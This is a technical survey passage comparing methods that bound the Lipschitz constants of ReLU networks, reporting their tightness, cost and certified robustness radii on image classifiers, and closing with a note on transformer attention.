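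Another option is to train the network with a smooth activation function from the start. Softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$, looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. Its derivative is the sigmoid, so its second derivative is at most 1/4. A sharper version, $\log(1 + e^{kz})/k$, stays within $0.69/k$ of the ReLU, but its second derivative reaches $k/4$, so closely approximating an existing ReLU network this way may give bounds too loose to use.

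The composition rule of Entesari and colleagues requires only a Lipschitz continuous Jacobian, so the activation function doesn't need a second derivative everywhere. For example, the exponential linear unit, in its usual form, equals $z$ for positive inputs and $e^z - 1$ for negative ones. Its slope is continuous, but its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at the origin. The composition rule applies to this activation, but Singla and Feizi's formula doesn't because it requires a Hessian.

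## How tight and how costly the methods are

The small network has only two ReLUs, so its true constants are easy to work out by hand. For trained networks, the most reliable check is to compare the bounds with an exact solver's results, which limits such comparisons to a few dozen neurons. Jordan and Dimakis made such a comparison in 2020 with their exact method, LipMIP.

### Errors against the true constant

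The first test used 20 networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, each with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. It computed each network's local Lipschitz constant in the max norm on 20 random boxes of radius 0.1. The second test covered the whole unit cube and used 20 networks trained on artificial data, each with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 20 to 30 ReLUs.

| Method | Type of result | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, unit cube | Time, unit cube |
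|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled gradients | lower bound | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 21 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | exact | 0 | 69 s | 0 | 39 s |
| Linear program | upper bound | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP-Network | not guaranteed | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| SeqLip | estimate | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% | 0.02 s |
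| Layer product | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

The linear program is the relaxation LipMIP starts from. SeqLip, by Virmaux and Scaman, looks for the worst activation pattern one layer at a time. The greedy search used here can miss that pattern, so SeqLip's result may be too low.

On the digits, Fast-Lip removed most of the layer product's excess over the exact value in two milliseconds. Computing the exact value took about 35,000 times as long. The LipSDP figures come from the version that uses the false inequality between neurons, so they are not proven bounds. The sound version has fewer constraints, so its values can only be the same or larger.

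On the unit cube, by contrast, LipSDP gave a much tighter bound than Fast-Lip. Fast-Lip works well when many neurons stay on or off throughout the region. Far more neurons can switch over a whole cube, and Fast-Lip then bounds each gradient entry using the worst activation pattern for that entry alone. LipSDP's bound doesn't depend on the region, so it stays the same while the true local constant rises towards the global one. Converting LipSDP's Euclidean bound to the max norm also increased it less, multiplying it by only 3.2 for the cube compared with 28 for the digits.

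Stopping LipMIP early saved little time unless a loose bound was acceptable. On networks trained on artificial data, LipMIP took 60 seconds on average to find the exact Lipschitz constant. After 15 seconds its bound was 70% too high, and getting within 9% took 51 seconds.

A separate test had 100 classes, so a certificate had to cover the 99 other classes. Bounding each score difference separately took 98 seconds, and the largest bound was 72. Using a single program for all of them took 6 seconds but gave a bound of 350, which would reduce the certified radius to about a fifth of what the separate bounds allow.

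### Why sampling falls short

CLEVER evaluated 512,000 gradients per box, about 500 times as many as plain sampling, but its estimate on the digits was still 37% below the true constant, compared with 42% for plain sampling. Using CLEVER's estimate in the margin certificate would give a radius 59% larger than the true constant would give. On the unit cube, CLEVER overestimated the constant, so no fixed correction would work in both cases.

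The number of inputs is probably part of the problem. A random point in a box changes each input by a random amount, and these changes mostly cancel in a weighted sum. If a neuron has 784 incoming weights of equal size, a random point typically moves its pre-activation by about 2% of the maximum possible, compared with 18% for ten inputs. Random sampling in a high-dimensional box therefore finds few activation patterns beyond those near the centre, while the steepest gradient may belong to a pattern that only a coordinated change to the inputs can reach.

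### The size of the region

In 2022, Shi and colleagues varied the region while keeping the network fixed. Their comparison included a three-layer network with 16 inputs and 64 neurons in each hidden layer. The table gives max-norm bounds for boxes of four sizes around the same point.

| Method | Radius 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| LipSDP, converted | 27.3 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
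| LipMIP, stopped after 1,000 s | 15.5 | 15.7 | 102.6 | 244.5 |
| LipBaB, stopped after about 60 s | 15.5 | 17.1 | 30.6 | 56.0 |
| RecurJac | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.3 | 65.3 |
| Straight lines | 15.5 | 16.0 | 17.5 | 40.3 |
| Straight lines with branching | 15.5 | 15.8 | 16.3 | 32.7 |

LipMIP finished on the two smaller boxes, so its first two values are exact. At radius 0.1 it ran out of time with a bound three times the layer product, which takes almost no time to compute. At radius 0.2 the straight-line bound without branching was also larger than the layer product, and LipSDP gave the smallest bound. A global bound is valid on every box, so a verifier can compute several bounds and keep the smallest.

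Depth had a similar effect. With eight layers of width 32 and a radius of 0.1, RecurJac gave a bound of 195, slightly more than the layer product of 181. The straight-line method gave 36 in 22 seconds, while LipSDP gave 49 after half an hour.

### What a bound of a million can certify

Shi and colleagues also tested image classifiers far too large for an exact solver. The table gives average bounds for boxes around 100 test images. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The constants cover all the scores jointly, so a lead of $m$ over the nearest rival class gives a certified radius of $m/(2L)$. The last column assumes pixel values from 0 to 1 and gives the lead needed, using the straight-line bound, to certify a change of 1/255 in every pixel, which is one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

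| Network | Layer product | RecurJac's relaxation | Straight lines | Time | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s | 5.4 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s | 43 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s | 146 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s | 8,231 |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s | 36 |
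| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s | 197 |

On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, which has about 94,000 ReLUs, the straight-line bound was almost 350 times smaller than the layer product and 12 times smaller than RecurJac's bound. But with a bound of a million, even a logit lead of 10, which means odds of 22,000 to 1 between the two classes, certifies a radius of only 0.000005. That is about 1/800 of a brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the certificate covers no other 8-bit image.

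The bounds are useful on the smallest network. Branching gives a bound of 397 there, so a lead of 10 is enough to certify the prediction against a change of three brightness steps.

The comparison gives no lower bounds for the large networks, so the upper bound of about a million could be far above the true Lipschitz constant or close to it. Sampling gradients would have narrowed this down with little computation. For example, a sampled slope of 500,000 would prove that no method could improve the bound by more than a factor of about two.

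### Changing the norm

A method's rank in one norm is a poor predictor of its rank in another. When Jordan and Dimakis repeated the digits test in the 1-norm, where the constant is the largest single gradient entry, Fast-Lip's excess fell to 43%, while the layer product's rose to 961% and LipSDP's to 16,147%.

Much of that last figure seems to come from an unnecessary conversion. According to the paper's appendix, they multiplied the LipSDP bound by 28 for the 1-norm too, but only the max norm requires this factor. The largest entry of a gradient never exceeds the gradient's Euclidean length, so the original bound is already valid for the 1-norm. Without the factor, the excess would be about 480%. On random networks with 16 inputs, dropping the corresponding factor of 4 would cut LipSDP's excess from 560% to 65%, making LipSDP tighter than Fast-Lip, whose excess is 168%.

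The remaining 480% is a real loss from bounding the wrong norm. If a gradient has 784 entries of equal size, its Euclidean length is 28 times its largest entry. The max-norm conversion is exact for this gradient, because its absolute entries add up to 28 times its length. This may be why the converted bound was only about twice the true constant in the first test. If a gradient has a single nonzero entry, its Euclidean length is exact for the 1-norm, but the converted max-norm bound is 28 times too large.

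The linear program and Fast-Lip gave identical errors in the 1-norm. The linear program did better in the max norm, presumably because it tracks which entries can be large together, but that doesn't matter when only one entry counts.

### Networks with a known constant

True values can come from networks built to have a known constant, as well as from exact solvers. Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, built ReLU networks whose Euclidean constant is exactly 1. Each weight matrix has norm 1 and maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next matrix stretches most. They also chose these directions to have no negative entries after the first layer, so the ReLUs pass them on unchanged. A step along one input direction therefore keeps its full length through the network, and no step can grow.

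LipSDP returned values close to 1 at every width and depth tested, though these tests also used the version with the false inequality. SeqLip was accurate when a genetic algorithm searched for the worst pattern, but often wrong with a greedy search. The quality of random sampling depended only on the number of inputs, not on depth.

Piat and colleagues warn that these networks are an easy special case. The layer product bound is exact on all of them, but it was 213% too high on the digit networks. A method that fails this test has a problem, but passing it is little evidence of how well the method works on ordinary networks.

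### Training for a tight product

These artificial networks also suggest training a network so that a quickly computed bound is nearly tight, instead of computing a better bound after training.

Ordinary training tends to increase both a network's true Lipschitz constant and the errors of the faster methods, as Jordan and Dimakis found when they tracked a small network with two inputs through training. Penalising the squares of the weights, a standard way to keep networks simple, led to a higher constant than using no penalty, while training on adversarial examples led to the lowest.

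*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* defends the layer product on the ground that training can remove its slack. It cites overestimates ranging from a factor of 100 to more than $10^{20}$, and traces them to four causes:

- **Neurons that never switch on.** The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x))$ is always 0, but its layer product is a million.
- **Biases.** They determine whether the neurons of a layer are steep at the same inputs, and matrix norms ignore them.
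- **Scaling.** Dividing a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged, but can make the product as large as we like.
- **Stretching that a later layer undoes.** If two square matrices multiply to the identity, the product of their norms is 1 only if each stretches all directions equally.

The third cause is easy to repair in a finished network. In the small network, dividing the first neuron's incoming weights by $\sqrt6$ and multiplying its outgoing weight by $\sqrt6$ lowers the Euclidean layer product from 9.62 to 6.71. No rescaling gives a lower product, but the true constant is 4.12. On a three-layer digit classifier of width 100, an optimiser that searched for good scales lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, which solves semidefinite programs, reached 17.88 in almost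 five minutes. Rescaling achieved just over half of ECLipsE's reduction in about a tenth of the time.

To address the other causes, the paper replaces the ReLU with an activation that outputs both the cosine and the sine of each neuron's pre-activation. Their slopes are $-\sin z$ and $\cos z$, whose squares sum to 1, so the activation preserves the length of every small change and a neuron's two slopes are never both zero. Biases are unnecessary because $\sin(z + b)$ equals $\sin b \cos z + \cos b \sin z$, so weights on the two outputs can produce the same shift. During training, a penalty on the layer product grows while the product is above its target and shrinks while it is below.

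The first experiment trained digit classifiers under ten limits on the Lipschitz bound, from 10 to 100, and compared the new method with four architectures that satisfy such a limit by construction. The new method reached the lowest training loss at the seven loosest limits. At 100, its loss was 2.5 times smaller than that of Sandwich, the best of the four architectures. Plain ReLU networks trained with the same penalty also beat Sandwich at the three loosest limits, so part of the gain came from the training method rather than the new activation.

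In the second experiment, networks had to compress digit images into 8 to 128 numbers and reconstruct them, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a learned norm. The new method's training error was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the standard linear method. None of the other networks improved on the linear method by more than about half a percent.

These results are weaker support for certification than they first appear. Both experiments use only MNIST, and test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit. The differences in certified radius are also smaller than the differences in training loss suggest. When one rival class dominates, the loss on a confidently classified image is about $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the lead. At the limit of 100, a loss 2.5 times smaller means a lead of about 18.6 instead of 17.7, so the certified radius is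 only 5% larger.

Tighter limits matter more. The best loss at a limit of 10 corresponds to a lead of about 8, less than half the lead at a limit of 100, but dividing by a bound ten times smaller makes the radius more than four times as large. At the three tightest limits, one of the existing architectures had the lowest loss. The method also requires training a new network, so only its rescaling helps with verifying one that is already trained.

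### Verifiers on both kinds of network

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much such training matters to a verifier. It compares several verifiers by the share of images for which each could prove that the network's answer stays right within a given Euclidean radius. Most of them bound the score differences directly, and the layer product serves as a baseline.

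α-CROWN and other methods that enclose each neuron in an interval give loose bounds for the Euclidean norm, because the intervals form a box whose corners lie far outside a ball. SDP-CROWN, introduced in 2025, uses semidefinite programming to derive linear bounds that account for an ellipsoid as well as the box, so it excludes the corners while keeping most of the speed of linear bound propagation.

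But SDP-CROWN's ellipsoids have to be upright, with axes parallel to the coordinate axes, and a weight matrix usually tilts them. The first layer of the small network turns a disc of radius 1 into a tilted ellipse with half-axes of 4.30 and 0.70. The smallest upright box around this ellipse has 2.5 times its area, and SDP-CROWN's upright ellipse has 3.6 times. SDP-CROWN uses the overlap of the box and the upright ellipse, which still includes pairs of pre-activations that no input in the disc produces.

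The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted ellipse, so it represents the first layer's pre-activations exactly, but errors in earlier layers carry over to later ones. The method also tunes the slopes of its linear bounds to the ellipse, whereas SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from α-CROWN.

Working with tilted shapes requires a limit on the largest eigenvalue of a big matrix, which is slow to enforce exactly. Chiu and colleagues use sums of the entries in each row instead. For the small network's first layer the matrix is

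$$W_1^\top W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 17 & -5 \\ -5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's largest eigenvalue is 18.5, and its largest row sum of absolute values, 22, is an upper bound on that eigenvalue. Rescaling the coordinates first lowers the bound to 18.5, which is exact in this example. For larger matrices, the bound can still exceed the largest eigenvalue after rescaling, because the row sums ignore the signs of the off-diagonal entries. In convolutional layers, most of these entries are 0 because two pixels interact only if they share a window, and a GPU can skip the zeros.

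The table covers five of the 14 networks. The first two were trained in a way that kept their Lipschitz constants small. The "attack" column gives the share of images that an attack failed to break, which is an upper bound on the share that any sound verifier can verify.

| Network | Radius | Attack | Layer product | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
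| MNIST, regularised | 0.3 | 84% | 77% | 0% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 24/255 | 55.5% | 39% | 7.5% | 49% | 51.5% | 54% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 0% | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 32/255 | 63.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |

The layer product proved between 29% and 77.5% of the images robust on the nine regularised networks, in about a second or less per image. It came within six percentage points of the best method on the first network in the table. It proved no images robust on the five unregularised networks. Affine-image propagation took up to 25 seconds per image on those five, and up to 49 seconds with branching.

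Regularising a network so that it can be certified with little computation may make it somewhat less robust. On the five regularised CIFAR-10 networks tested at radius 24/255, between 47% and 59.5% of the images survived the attack. On one adversarially trained network, 63.5% survived at the larger radius of 32/255, although on another only 53% did. This is weak evidence because the networks differ in other ways, but interval training shows a similar trade-off between provability and accuracy.

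### Larger models and transformers

According to Chiu and colleagues, full semidefinite verifiers remain impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons, while linear bound propagation can run on networks with millions. A method that runs may still prove nothing useful, as with the bound of a million. All the networks in their comparison are fully connected or convolutional image classifiers, so it doesn't cover transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

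Transformers pose a more basic problem, because their attention layers multiply signals together. An attention layer scores each pair of positions in a text by a product of their signals, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average for each position. Take three positions with the values 0, $a$ and $-a$, and let the score of a pair be the product of its two values. The slope of the first position's output with respect to its own value is then

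$$\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 a^2.$$

For $a = 1$ the slope is 1, and for $a = 10$ it is 67. Like the gates discussed earlier, such a layer has no global Lipschitz constant, so the layer product bound doesn't exist for it.

A verifier can still bound the slope on a region where the signals are limited, or the layer can be redesigned. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reviews the Lipschitz continuity of attention and covers transformers designed to be Lipschitz continuous.
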